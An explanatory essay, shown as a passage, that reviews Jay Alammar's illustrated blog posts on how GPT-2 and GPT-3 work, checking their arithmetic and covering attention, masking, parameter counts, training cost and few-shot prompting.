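# Jay Alammar's "The Illustrated GPT-2" and "How GPT3 Works"

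## Background on Jay Alammar, GPT-2 and GPT-3

*The Illustrated GPT-2* (2019) and *How GPT3 Works* (2020) are blog posts by Jay Alammar, a machine-learning engineer and writer. He uses mostly drawings and animations to explain how GPT-2 and GPT-3, two language models from the American company OpenAI, produce text. A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text from what comes before it, and it can produce whole passages by repeating that prediction. Both posts came out more than two years before ChatGPT, the chat program that brought such models to the general public.

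### Alammar's career and aims

Alammar took a degree in computer science at the University of Kansas in 2006 and trained in user interface design two years later, according to *Jay Alammar*, his profile on the company staff directory The Org. He has run his blog independently since 2015. He wrote machine-learning lessons for the online school Udacity in 2017 and 2018 before becoming a partner at STV, a venture capital fund. The software conference QCon London billed him on its *Speaker* page as "VC and Machine Learning Explainer" and mentioned the Udacity lessons. He was working at STV when he wrote the GPT-2 post. By the time of the GPT-3 post, he was either still there or newly at Arpeggio, where he did machine-learning research and development; The Org gives only the year of that move, 2020.

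Alammar joined Cohere in 2021. Cohere competes with OpenAI, training language models and selling access to them, but he had finished both posts before he worked for any such company. In a later blog post, *Applying massive language models in the real world with Cohere*, he described his job as helping companies and developers use the models. Teaching remained a large part of it for some years. When Bouchard interviewed him for *Large Language Models*, he was running Cohere's educational site, LLM University. He is now director and engineering fellow, and the author note in Grootendorst and Alammar's *An Illustrated Guide to AI Agents* (2026) describes his research on making language models better at using tools and acting as agents.

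That book is one of three he has written with Maarten Grootendorst, a Dutch data scientist. The best known is *Hands-On Large Language Models* (2024), which is for Python programmers. Grootendorst writes in *Books* that it has almost 300 custom illustrations and is one of the best sellers from its publisher, O'Reilly.

Alammar has been open about writing as a learner. In *The Illustrated Transformer* (2018), which the GPT-2 post follows, he told readers that he had never come across self-attention, the post's central idea, until he read the research paper he was explaining. He spent about 100 hours over six weeks preparing a 2019 conference talk on a related subject, and ended up with 200 slides. He wrote on his blog that he had tried to be "introductory but not shallow". The audience was experienced software engineers who might know no machine learning. Before the GPT-3 post, he started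 a video series for the general public, with the stated aim of getting people to think about machine learning away from the hype.

### The post that came first

*The Illustrated Transformer* explains the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. (A neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic, with settings that training adjusts.) Alammar said he planned to "oversimplify things a bit" for people without deep knowledge of the field. He starts with a closed box that takes in a sentence in one language and puts out a translation. Then he opens the box, finds two stacks of parts, opens one of the parts, and continues down to individual lists of numbers, which he draws as rows of coloured boxes. He works through the calculation for single words before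 repeating it in the matrix form that real programs use.

Alammar was a newcomer when he wrote *The Illustrated Transformer*, an oversimplified account, but he had unusually well-qualified readers before publication. He thanks six people for comments on drafts, all of them among the eight people who wrote *Attention Is All You Need*. For *The Illustrated GPT-2* he thanks five, none of them from OpenAI. Four of the five had worked on an earlier Google model whose design GPT-2 closely resembles. These readers were therefore experts on the architecture but had no inside knowledge of how OpenAI had built GPT-2.

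Alammar meant the GPT-2 post to supplement his earlier one, *The Illustrated Transformer*. He hoped that the "visual language" of his drawings would make later transformer models easier to explain as their insides changed, and he named two candidates from 2019, Transformer-XL and XLNet. Within a year he used the approach again in *How GPT3 Works*, which draws the model as a stack of layers with words travelling up through it and refers the reader to *The Illustrated GPT-2* for the contents of a layer. He could do that because OpenAI had changed the scale of the model far more than its design. An expanded version of *The Illustrated Transformer*, covering changes to transformers over the following years, became chapter 3 of *Hands-On Large Language Models*.

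### Tokens, parameters and embeddings

Alammar introduces language models through the phone keyboard that suggests the next word. GPT-2, he writes, is basically that feature, only much larger and more sophisticated. The comparison is a fair one for the task, which has a compact mathematical statement. Given the first pieces of a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Multiplying these probabilities along the text gives the probability of the whole:

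P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ is the first piece, w₂ the second, and the vertical bar means "given". After "A robot must obey the", a well-trained model should assign "orders" a much higher probability than "banana". To generate text, a program picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

The pieces are called tokens. A token is usually a word or part of a word. Common English words tend to have their own token, while rare ones are split into several. GPT-2 has a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Alammar uses "word" and "token" interchangeably in most of his explanation and acknowledges this at the end of the first part.

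A parameter is a number inside a model that training adjusts. For example, a program might estimate a taxi fare by multiplying the distance by some number. That number is its only parameter, and training compares the estimates with real fares and adjusts the number until the errors are small. Language models learn in the same general way, from their errors in predicting the next token, but the smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters and GPT-3 has 175 billion.

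A neural network can only do arithmetic, so each token must first be converted to numbers. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. Alammar's 2019 post *The Illustrated Word2vec* compares it to a personality test, in which five scores can describe a good deal about someone. In the smallest GPT-2, each embedding has 768 numbers. Nobody chooses or labels these numbers. They are also parameters, and training tends to give similar embeddings to tokens that occur in similar contexts. With about 50,000 tokens, the embedding table holds some 38 million parameters, close to a third of the smallest GPT-2's total.

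Most of the remaining parameters are in the transformer's blocks, a stack of layers with identical structure. In each block, self-attention mixes information from other tokens into the representation of the current one, and a small neural network then processes the result. The original transformer had both encoder and decoder blocks. GPT-2 uses decoder blocks, while BERT, its best-known contemporary, uses encoder blocks.

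### Encoder and decoder

Google's researchers designed the first transformer for translation, which divides naturally into reading the source sentence and writing the translation. Given the French sentence "je suis étudiant", one of Alammar's examples, a stack of six encoder blocks processes all of it at once. Because all of the French is available from the start, self-attention in the encoder can draw on words both before and after the current one. A stack of six decoder blocks then produces the English one word at a time: "I", "am", "a", "student". Unlike an encoder block, a decoder block has an extra attention layer that takes in the encoder's results, and its self-attention is masked so that no position can use words to its right. Without the mask, the model could learn to copy the next word from the full English sentence during training, which would not work later because that word would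 not have been generated yet.

Researchers soon found that one stack was enough for many purposes. In 2018 another team at Google kept only the encoder blocks and built BERT, which learns by filling in words blanked out of a sentence. OpenAI instead kept only the decoder blocks for GPT-2, a design Alammar traces back to *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, the 2018 Google paper whose authors later read his draft.

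A sentence from *The Illustrated Transformer* shows the consequence: "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired." In Alammar's drawing of the encoder, the representation of "it" takes in something from both "animal" and "tired". BERT can do the same, since it uses encoder blocks. GPT-2 can't use "tired" when it processes "it", because "tired" comes later, and it doesn't revise "it" after reaching "tired", although the later word can still draw on the earlier one. This is a serious handicap for analysing a finished sentence but not for continuing an unfinished one, where there are no later words to use. Alammar calls the choice a trade-off, in which BERT gained context from both sides and gave up the ability to produce text one token after another.

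The word "decoder" can mislead here, since GPT-2 has no encoder and decodes nothing. Without an encoder, OpenAI had no use for the extra attention layer, and removing it leaves a block that is nearly the same as an encoder block with a mask. Still, specialists already commonly divided models into encoder-decoder, encoder-only and decoder-only. Jesse Vig's *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019), which appeared about two months before Alammar's post, uses the same terms. Vig had adapted an interactive tool for viewing attention in the original transformer to work with BERT and GPT-2. Alammar had recommended a version of the original tool to his readers in 2018.

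### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

GPT stands for "Generative Pre-trained Transformer". Jay Mody explains in *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy* (2023) that "generative" means the model produces text, and "pre-trained" means it has learned from large amounts of existing text. OpenAI presented the first GPT in June 2018.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but, unusually, published only the smallest of its four versions at first. It said it was worried that people might use the model to generate misleading news stories, impersonate others online or automate spam. It released the other three versions over the next nine months.

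| Parameters in GPT-2 version | OpenAI's original figure | Publicly available from |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 117 million | February 2019 |
| 355 million | 345 million | May 2019 |
| 774 million | 762 million | 20 August 2019 |
| 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | November 2019 |

Alammar published *The Illustrated GPT-2* in mid-August 2019, about a week before the third release. Only the two smallest versions were public then, and he takes nearly all his worked numbers from the smallest. He had to estimate the storage needed for the largest, writing that it "could take up more than 6.5 GBs" because it was 13 times the size of the smallest. When OpenAI released the largest version in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

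The GPT-3 paper followed on 28 May 2020. *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a technical overview from the same year, presents the growth in model size as part of a trend, with the largest models growing at least tenfold every year. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was steeper, at more than a hundredfold in about fifteen months. From June 2020, OpenAI let selected applicants send text to GPT-3 over the internet and get text back, and the waiting list lasted until November 2021. It did not publish the model itself, so outsiders could not count GPT-3's parameters in published code the way Alammar had counted GPT-2's.

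Most people that summer therefore knew GPT-3 from other people's demonstrations. Alammar opened *How GPT3 Works* by remarking that the tech world was "abuzz with GPT3 hype", and offered to remove the "aura of mystery". He published it in late July 2020, and the programmer Simon Willison linked to it on his blog on 30 July, calling it a "nice essay full of custom animations".

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It ran on a descendant of GPT-3 and still predicted one token at a time, much as Alammar had drawn it. But OpenAI had trained it further, using model answers written by people and their rankings of the program's attempts, so that it would respond to a request instead of just continuing the text. GPT-2 and the GPT-3 of mid-2020 had no such training, and either might well have followed a question with more questions. Alammar's two posts, which predate ChatGPT, don't cover this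 training, but he has discussed it since. The outline of a 2025 talk, PyData's *Jay Alammar*, lists next-word prediction as the first of several training stages, followed by instruction-tuning, preference-tuning and reinforcement learning.

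## The Illustrated GPT-2 and its account of text generation

In *The Illustrated GPT-2*, Alammar follows a token up through the model, then returns to explain self-attention in detail, and ends with a short section on uses other than writing prose. Most of his example sentences come from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, including "A robot must obey the orders given it by human beings".

### One token's path through the model

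Suppose GPT-2 has to continue "A robot must obey the orders given it". The model looks up the embedding of the latest token, "it", in a table with one row for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. In the smallest version, each embedding is a list of 768 numbers. The embedding is the same wherever "it" appears, so the model adds to it another list of 768 numbers that represents the token's position. In Alammar's example this is position 9, because a start marker comes before "A". The model has 1,024 of these position lists, so it can't handle more than 1,024 tokens at once.

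The sum of the two lists enters the first of 12 blocks, where self-attention and the small neural network turn it into 768 new numbers for the next block. Each block has its own parameters. A block's output is the same size as its input, so OpenAI could build larger models by adding blocks, up to 48 in the largest GPT-2.

At the top of the stack, the model compares the final vector, which is a list of numbers, with every row of the embedding table it used at the start. It does this with a dot product, which multiplies the numbers at matching positions in the two lists and adds up the products. This gives 50,257 scores, one for each token that might come next. Here "by" should get a high score. The vector that began as a representation of "it" has become a prediction of what follows "it", which is easy to miss when an explanation describes a word moving up a stack.

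### Choosing the next token

The simplest rule is always to take the token with the highest score, but this can get GPT-2 stuck in a loop. Alammar again compares the model to a phone keyboard. If you keep tapping the first suggestion, you sometimes get stuck in a loop, and the only way out is to tap the second or third.

The usual remedy is to draw the next token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen. Alammar writes that the score serves as the probability, but this skips a step. Scores can be negative and don't add up to 1, so the program first converts them to probabilities with softmax, a function also used in self-attention.

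Drawing from the whole vocabulary also has a drawback, because tens of thousands of unlikely tokens can add up to a real chance of picking a bad one. Top-k sampling draws only from the k highest-scoring tokens. Suppose that after "A robot must obey the" the model gives "orders" a probability of 60%, "law" 20%, and everything else the remaining 20%. With k set to 2, "orders" and "law" become the only candidates, with chances of 75% and 25%. With k set to 1, the program always picks the top token. Alammar suggests 40 as a middle ground, and OpenAI used the same value for some of its own samples. He calls top-k a "parameter" of GPT-2, but it is a setting the user chooses when running the model, not one of the 124 million numbers that training adjusts.

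The program then adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the model again, a process called autoregressive generation. It stops when the text reaches 1,024 tokens or the model produces an end-of-text token. The program never revises an earlier choice, so an unlucky one stays in the input for every later prediction.

### Self-attention

Alammar uses the Second Law to show why a model needs context. In the full sentence, "it" refers to the robot, "such orders" refers to the orders mentioned a few words earlier, and "the First Law" refers to a different sentence. To combine this information, the model first multiplies each token's current vector by tables of parameters to produce query, key and value vectors.

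Alammar compares self-attention to searching a filing cabinet, an analogy he calls crude. The query is a sticky note with a topic on it, the keys are the folder labels, and the values are the folders' contents. A person would pull out the folder with the matching label, but self-attention takes something from every folder, and more from those whose labels match better.

For "it", the model takes the dot product of its query with the key of each token so far, including "it" itself. Each token now has a score. Softmax turns the scores into weights:

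weight of a token = e^(its score) ÷ (the sum of e^(score) over all the tokens)

Raising e (about 2.718) to any power gives a positive result, and dividing each result by the sum of all the results makes the weights add up to 1. The model then multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the products.

In Alammar's example, "robot" gets 50% of the weight, "a" gets 30% and "it" gets 19%, which leaves 1% for all the other tokens. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so "robot" would get these weights relative to the other two if it scored 0.51 higher than "a" and 0.97 higher than "it". He gives no source for the percentages, so they are best treated as an illustration.

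The filing cabinet analogy describes a single block well but a stack of blocks less well, because the contents of the folders change from block to block. By the second block, the vector for "robot" already contains some information from "a", so what "it" takes from "robot" can include information about the words before "robot".

### Heads and the feed-forward network

All of this describes one attention head. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 in each block, or 144 in total, and Alammar's percentages would come from just one. The model turns the 768 numbers for a token into 2,304, enough for a query, a key and a value of 768 numbers each. It splits each of those into 12 pieces of 64 numbers, one for each head. The heads score tokens separately, so one can put most of its weight on "robot" while another puts it on "given".

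The model joins the 12 heads' results end to end, which makes 768 numbers again. Alammar calls this a "Frankenstein's-monster of hidden states" because each stretch of 64 numbers comes from a different head. Another table of parameters, the projection, mixes these stretches into a single vector.

The feed-forward network, the second half of the block, processes each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072 and then reduces them back to 768. Alammar explains that the original transformer used the same fourfold expansion, from 512 to 2,048, and that it seems to give models enough capacity.

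He doesn't mention GELU, the function between the two steps, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero. Without it, the expansion to 3,072 would add nothing to what the model can compute, because two multiplications in a row by tables of numbers are equivalent to a single multiplication by another table.

### Masking the later words

To explain masking, Alammar uses the four words "robot must obey orders" and treats each as one token. The scores form a four-by-four table, with a row for each token the model is processing and a column for each token it might draw on. In the first row, the model can draw only on "robot" itself, which gets 100% of the weight. In the second row, for "must", the weights are 48% for "robot" and 52% for "must".

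A score difference of 0.08 produces that split. If "robot" scores 0 and "must" scores 0.08, the exponentials are 1 and about 1.083. Dividing each by their sum, 2.083, gives 48% for "robot" and 52% for "must".

The other two tokens in the row, "obey" and "orders", come later and should have no influence. Alammar first writes that the model "always scores the future tokens as 0". A few lines later, he says the mask sets their scores to minus infinity or a huge negative number before softmax. If "score" means the same thing in both places, the first version is wrong, because e to the power 0 is 1, so a token with a score of 0 still gets some weight. With "obey" and "orders" at 0, the four exponentials would be 1, 1.083, 1 and 1, and those two tokens would get 2 ÷ 4.083 of the weight, or about 49%.

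A huge negative score does work, because e raised to such a power is effectively zero. "Robot" and "must" then share the whole weight, 48% to 52%. Alammar says GPT-2 uses minus one billion; it actually uses minus ten billion, but the effect is the same. A lesson from the online school DeepLearning.AI, *the matrix math for calculating masked self attention*, gives an equivalent method: adding zero to the scores to keep and minus infinity to the scores to hide, then applying softmax.

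The confusion probably arises because Alammar uses "score" for the numbers both before and after softmax. Earlier in the post he defines it as the dot product followed by softmax, and by that definition the later words do score 0. A beginner programming the step from the first description could easily put the zeros in the wrong place.

### Why the mask saves so much work

The mask lets OpenAI train GPT-2 on every position in a text at once. The correct answers are the input shifted along by one token, as Hugging Face, which distributes GPT-2, explains in its description of the model. The model should predict "must" from "robot", "obey" from "robot must", and "orders" from "robot must obey". It makes all these predictions in one run, and the mask hides the answer from each.

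Alammar describes the four rows as a batch of four examples, which can confuse readers who meet the word elsewhere. A batch is normally several separate texts processed together, but his rows are four positions in the same text. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al.), which introduced GPT-2, gives a batch size of 512 and a length of 1,024 tokens, so the model makes about half a million predictions each time training adjusts its parameters.

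The model also produces scores at every position when it generates text, though only the last set is useful then. The tutorial *Generative Pre-Trained Transformers (GPT)* shows this with code that checks that GPT-2 returns one set of scores for each input token and then selects the last.

The mask also lets the model store the keys and values of earlier tokens and reuse them during generation. Because no token draws on later ones, adding a word to the end of a text doesn't change the calculations for the words before it. In Alammar's example, the model computes a key and a value for "a" in every block and keeps them. When it processes "robot", it computes a new query, key and value for that token only. It doesn't need to keep the old queries, since each query is used only for its own token.

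Storing keys and values saves more computation as the text gets longer. To generate 100 tokens from a start marker without storing them, the model would have to process 1 token, then 2, then 3, and so on up to 100, for a total of 5,050. With storage, it processes 100. This takes more memory. The smallest GPT-2 stores 18,432 numbers for each token, because each of its 12 blocks keeps one key and one value of 768 numbers each. Hugging Face's GPT-2 software uses this storage by default.

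### What the explanation leaves out

Alammar lists several simplifications he made. Some affect only the drawings, where he rotates vectors to save space and varies the number of boxes that represent a vector. He also notes that he shows the model in use, when it processes one token at a time, whereas in training it processes many at once.

Calling tokens "words" leaves out more detail. GPT-2's vocabulary comes from byte pair encoding, which starts with small units and repeatedly merges pairs that often occur together. Radford and colleagues started from the 256 possible values of a byte, the basic unit of computer storage, so that GPT-2 could represent any text. They found that the ordinary method wasted vocabulary entries on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so they blocked merges between letters and punctuation.

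Alammar also admits that he says little about layer normalization, although he calls it "pretty important". This step rescales the numbers in a vector to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then adjusts them with learned parameters. It keeps the numbers from growing or shrinking out of control as they pass through the stack. GPT-2 applies it before self-attention and before the feed-forward network in each block, and once more after the last block.

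Two other omissions are not on his list, though he had explained both in *The Illustrated Transformer*. One is the scaling of scores. GPT-2 divides each dot product by 8, the square root of the 64 numbers in a head's query, before applying softmax. *The Illustrated GPT-2* doesn't mention the division, and its caption for this step has only the dot product. The effect can be large. If two tokens have dot products that differ by 8, the division reduces the difference to 1, and the weights are 73% and 27%. Without it, the higher-scoring token would have a weight of 99.97%.

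The more serious omission is the residual connection, which adds a step's input to its output. GPT-2 has one around self-attention and another around the feed-forward network. Self-attention therefore adds its blend of values to the whole vector for the token "it". Each block adds to the vector in this way, so the original stays in the sum through the last block. In Alammar's account, only the blend goes from self-attention to the feed-forward network, and "it" contributes just 19% of that blend. A reader could reasonably conclude that most of the information in that token's vector is lost.

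### The missing seven million parameters

Near the end of the second part, Alammar adds up the parameters of the smallest GPT-2 and gets 124 million, while OpenAI had announced 117 million. "I'm not sure why", he writes, and asks readers to correct him if he is wrong.

He hadn't. The total follows from the sizes already given:

| Part of the smallest GPT-2 | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
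| Token embeddings | 50,257 × 768 | 38,597,376 |
| Position vectors | 1,024 × 768 | 786,432 |
| Blocks | 12 × 7,087,872 | 85,054,464 |
| Final layer normalization | 2 × 768 | 1,536 |
| Total | | 124,439,808 |

Self-attention has 2.36 million of the 7.09 million parameters in a block, and the feed-forward network has 4.72 million, with a few thousand more for layer normalization. Although the feed-forward network is twice the size of self-attention, Alammar gives it a few short paragraphs and self-attention most of the post. The online calculator *GPT-2 Parameter Counter* gives the same total for the whole model. Computing the output scores adds no parameters because the model reuses the embedding table. A separate table would have brought the total to 163 million.

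OpenAI (2019) confirmed on the front page of its GPT-2 code that the small model has 124 million parameters and wrote that its original counts "were wrong due to an error". The page lists the 774 million version as available and the largest as unreleased, so this wording dates from between late August and November 2019, soon after Alammar's post.

OpenAI doesn't identify the error there, but the arithmetic points to a likely one. The first GPT had a smaller vocabulary of 40,478 tokens, according to the settings file that Hugging Face publishes for it. Putting that number in place of 50,257 reproduces the announced size of all four versions of GPT-2:

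| Blocks | Numbers per embedding | Announced (millions) | Count with 50,257 tokens | Count with 40,478 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 768 | 117 | 124.4 | 116.9 |
| 24 | 1,024 | 345 | 354.8 | 344.8 |
| 36 | 1,280 | 762 | 774.0 | 761.5 |
| 48 | 1,600 | 1,542 | 1,557.6 | 1,542.0 |

Four matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. It seems that someone at OpenAI counted the parameters using the first GPT's vocabulary but GPT-2's values for everything else. Also using the first GPT's shorter limit of 512 tokens would give 344.3 and 760.9 million for the two middle versions, which don't round to the announced figures.

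The error may also have affected Alammar's estimate of storage. At four bytes per parameter, the smallest model needs 498 megabytes, which matches his figure of 500. He says the largest model is 13 times that size, which fits the announced parameter counts, but the corrected counts give a ratio of about 12.5 and storage of about 6.2 gigabytes instead of 6.5.

### Translation, summaries and music

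Alammar closes with other uses of the decoder-only design. *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences* (Liu, Saleh et al., 2018) introduced the design to handle much longer inputs, and used it to write Wikipedia articles from source documents. Alammar describes the task a little differently, as reading the body of an article and writing its opening section. He adds that the same design can translate without an encoder, and can compose piano music if the tokens represent notes and how hard the player strikes the keys.

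## How GPT3 Works and its account of scale and training

Alammar first explained GPT-3 in a Twitter thread in July 2020, then expanded it into *How GPT3 Works* later that month. The post is much shorter than *The Illustrated GPT-2* and spends more of its space on training, which the earlier post hardly covers.

### Training by prediction

In Alammar's training animations, a window slides along a sentence and cuts it into examples. "A robot must obey" would give three: "a" followed by "robot", "a robot" followed by "must", and "a robot must" followed by "obey". The model predicts the next word from the first part of an example. The prediction is wrong, so a program calculates the error and updates the model to do slightly better next time. Training repeats these steps millions of times.

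He doesn't explain how to calculate the error. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the model gives "obey" a probability of 10%, the error is 2.30. At 20% it is 1.61, and at 100% it is zero. A prediction is therefore wrong by degrees, and a model that ranks "obey" first still has something to correct unless it was certain. The program then works out a slope for each parameter, meaning how fast the error would rise if that parameter increased slightly. In its simplest form, the update is:

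new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × slope

The learning rate keeps each step small. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), gives a rate of 0.00006 for the full-size model.

The sliding window fairly represents what GPT-3 learned from, but OpenAI didn't need to cut the text up this way. GPT-3 masks later tokens, as GPT-2 does, so one run over 2,048 tokens gives a prediction at every position. OpenAI updated the parameters after about every 3.2 million tokens, or some 1,560 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Training on 300 billion tokens therefore takes about 94,000 updates, so "millions" is too high for the number of updates. It is also far too low for the number of predictions, which was about 300 billion.

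Alammar also describes the dataset as 300 billion tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on that many tokens, but drew them from a collection of 499 billion. Brown and colleagues sampled more heavily from the sources they considered better, so GPT-3 went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times but saw less than half of the filtered web pages that made up most of the collection.

### 2,048 tracks and 96 layers

GPT-3 can process 2,048 tokens at once, twice as many as GPT-2. Alammar draws the positions as parallel tracks and follows one that takes in "robotics" and outputs "A" after 96 layers. Self-attention connects the tracks in every layer, although they look separate in the picture.

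Alammar names one change from GPT-2's design, the "alternating dense and sparse self-attention layers", but does not explain it. In a dense layer, each token can draw on every earlier one, so a full window requires scoring about 2.1 million pairs of tokens per attention head. A sparse layer limits each token to a band of nearby tokens. If that band were 256 tokens wide, a hypothetical figure, each head would score about 490,000 pairs. Sparse attention reduces computation but does not change the number of parameters.

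The post's figure of 1.8 billion parameters per layer is easy to check. If the vectors have length d, self-attention has four tables of d × d parameters, for the queries, keys, values and projection. The feed-forward network, with the same fourfold expansion as in GPT-2, adds 8 × d², so a layer has about 12 × d² parameters. In the Twitter thread, Alammar wrote that he was "HORRIFIED" to infer that d was 12,288, which is also the figure in Brown and colleagues' paper. That gives 1.81 billion parameters per layer. GPT-3's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, the same as GPT-2's, according to notes on the video lesson *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs*.

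| Part of GPT-3 | Calculation | Parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 96 × 12 × 12,288² | 173.95 |
| Token embeddings | 50,257 × 12,288 | 0.62 |
| Position vectors | 2,048 × 12,288 | 0.03 |
| Total | | 174.6 |

The few million parameters missing from this table don't affect the rounding to 175 billion. Alammar's remark that the parameters sit in "hundreds of matrices" is also correct, since six matrices in each of 96 layers makes 576.

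Alammar emphasizes GPT-3's 96 layers, which he calls the "depth" in deep learning, but most of the growth in parameters from GPT-2 came from width, the length of the vectors. The largest GPT-2 had 48 layers, so the added depth only doubled the parameter count. The vectors became 7.68 times longer, and because the parameter count depends on the square of their length, this multiplied it by 59.

### The $4.6 million estimate

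Alammar reports an estimate that training GPT-3 took "355 GPU years" and cost $4.6 million. A GPU year is one year of running a single GPU, the kind of chip used to train neural networks. Both figures come from *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, by Chuan Li of Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs.

Li started with the 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations needed to train the model. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections, and 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion gives the same total. Li divided it by 28 trillion operations a second, a theoretical speed for Nvidia's V100 chip, and got 355 years. The lowest rental price Li could find was $1.50 an hour:

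355 × 365 × 24 × $1.50 = $4.66 million

This is what a customer might have paid Lambda for one perfectly efficient run. OpenAI did use V100s, but in a cluster that Microsoft provided, and Li had no figures for what that cost. The estimate also leaves out staff, experiments and the seven smaller models that OpenAI trained for the same paper. It could be too low, since chips rarely reach their theoretical speed, or too high, since the V100 has special circuits with a theoretical speed four times higher. At that speed the bill would have been under $1.2 million, though Li didn't expect the full gain in practice. Alammar reports the result as an estimate but doesn't mention these assumptions.

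### Few-shot prompting

The post has only a few lines on few-shot prompting, the subject of the GPT-3 paper's main finding. Few-shot prompting means putting a few worked examples in the input so that the model continues the pattern, without any change to its parameters. The input might ask for a translation from English to French, give "sea otter => loutre de mer" and "peppermint => menthe poivrée", and end with "cheese =>". GPT-3 should then produce "fromage". Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as the context window could hold, and compared the results with giving one example or none.

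| Test (accuracy, %) | No examples | One | Several | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA: last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA: general knowledge | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| StoryCloze: choosing a story's ending | 83.2 | 84.7 | 87.7 | 91.8 |
| Natural Questions: detailed factual questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |

Most of the other systems had extra training for the specific test, and those in the two factual tests could also look things up. GPT-3 was weaker on some reading comprehension tests and at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

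On LAMBADA, the examples showed that the answer should be exactly one word. Without them, a model may reasonably continue the sentence instead of finishing it. The same examples reduced the accuracy of the smallest model in the paper by almost 20%. Examples generally helped larger models more, which was OpenAI's argument for building such a large model.

Alammar says the post is "not a discussion of what is novel" about GPT-3, and that the main novelty is its "ridiculously large scale". He introduces examples with a demonstration in which GPT-3 turned a description into code for React, a toolkit for building web pages. His "assumption" is that the examples and the description all go into the input, with specific tokens separating them. He was right that the examples go into the input. In their own tests, Brown and colleagues separated the examples with one or two line breaks, though he couldn't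 have learned from their paper how someone else had set up the React demonstration.

Alammar then looks forward to fine-tuning, which updates the model's parameters for a particular task: "The possibilities will be even more amazing." Brown and colleagues had left fine-tuning for later because they wanted to do without it, as it usually takes thousands of labelled examples for every new task. The post thus treats the paper's central result as a stopgap. Still, Alammar was right that more training would matter, as ChatGPT later showed.

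There is a good case for leaving out few-shot prompting, because Alammar set out to explain the mechanism and few-shot prompting doesn't change it. The examples are tokens like any others. They pass through the same 96 layers, and self-attention carries information from them to later tokens. A reader who has followed the animations can work out how examples can affect the output.

It is harder to explain why they work so well, and specialists didn't know in 2020. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from the examples or recognizes one from its training. Li leaned towards recognition, with the examples filtering patterns stored in the parameters. But GPT-3 also got some five-digit additions right, and Li doubted that the training text contained enough of them to memorize.

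Alammar promises to "remove the aura of mystery" around GPT-3, and he does so for the procedure. Readers learn that GPT-3 is a fixed set of numbers, that all the demonstrations that summer came from the same trained model, and that it writes one token at a time. They don't learn what it can do. Alammar himself writes that the "magic" happens in the layers, and nothing in his drawings would lead a reader to expect Li's report that GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right but fewer than 10% of five-digit ones.

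### A dispute over design and behaviour

In December 2025, programmers on the forum Hacker News argued over how useful explanations like this are, in a discussion of *The Illustrated Transformer*. A user called libraryofbabel had found the drawings very helpful for learning the basics but of little use at work, and warned that expecting to understand a model's behaviour by studying its design is "a trap". As late as 2023, many people had confidently argued from the design and the training method that language models would never do well on new problems in coding or mathematics, and libraryofbabel wrote that "we were wrong".

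They were wrong, and the user attributed this to a change in training. Developers had started giving models huge numbers of problems with checkable answers and rewarding the correct ones, a change that doesn't show up in a diagram of the layers.

Another exchange shows how little one can conclude from the transformer design. One user argued that models write better code when they add many comments, because of how transformers handle position and earlier text. Another user gave the same reason for claiming that fewer comments improve the code. Libraryofbabel called the first argument a "just-so story", and the user who made it agreed that it was an untested hypothesis.

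On the other side, roadside_picnic wrote that engineers who know the internals get much better results than those who treat a model as a "magic box", because they can foresee failures and find their causes. This user would test an engineer on speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model proposes several tokens and the large one checks them. Getting it to work requires detailed knowledge of how a model turns scores into probabilities and tokens. Another user replied that this is plumbing, and that whoever builds it knows no more than anyone else about why the model reasons as it does. Libraryofbabel eventually conceded to a third engineer, holtkam2, that knowing the lower levels of a system helps with the most difficult bugs.

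These are anecdotes from anonymous professionals, but they are compatible, because the successes on roadside_picnic's side mostly concern running a model, while the failures libraryofbabel describes concern predicting its abilities. Alammar's posts are useful for running a model. A developer who knows about GPT-3's 2,048 tracks can see why it can't take in a whole book, but knowing how many layers a model has won't show whether it can prove a theorem. To answer that kind of question, libraryofbabel thought, someone would have to examine a trained model's parameters.

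### Looking inside a trained model

Alammar began to do this on a small scale later in 2020. In *Interfaces for Explaining Transformer Language Models*, he wrote that understanding of why these models work so well lagged behind their progress. He presented interactive displays of what happens inside GPT-2 as it processes a particular text, and released Ecco, a free Python library for making them.

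One display shows input saliency, a measure of how much each input token affected the choice of an output token. Ecco calculates how sensitive the chosen token's score is to small changes in each number of an input token's embedding. It multiplies each sensitivity by the corresponding number in the embedding, takes the length of the resulting vector, and converts the lengths for all the input tokens to percentages.

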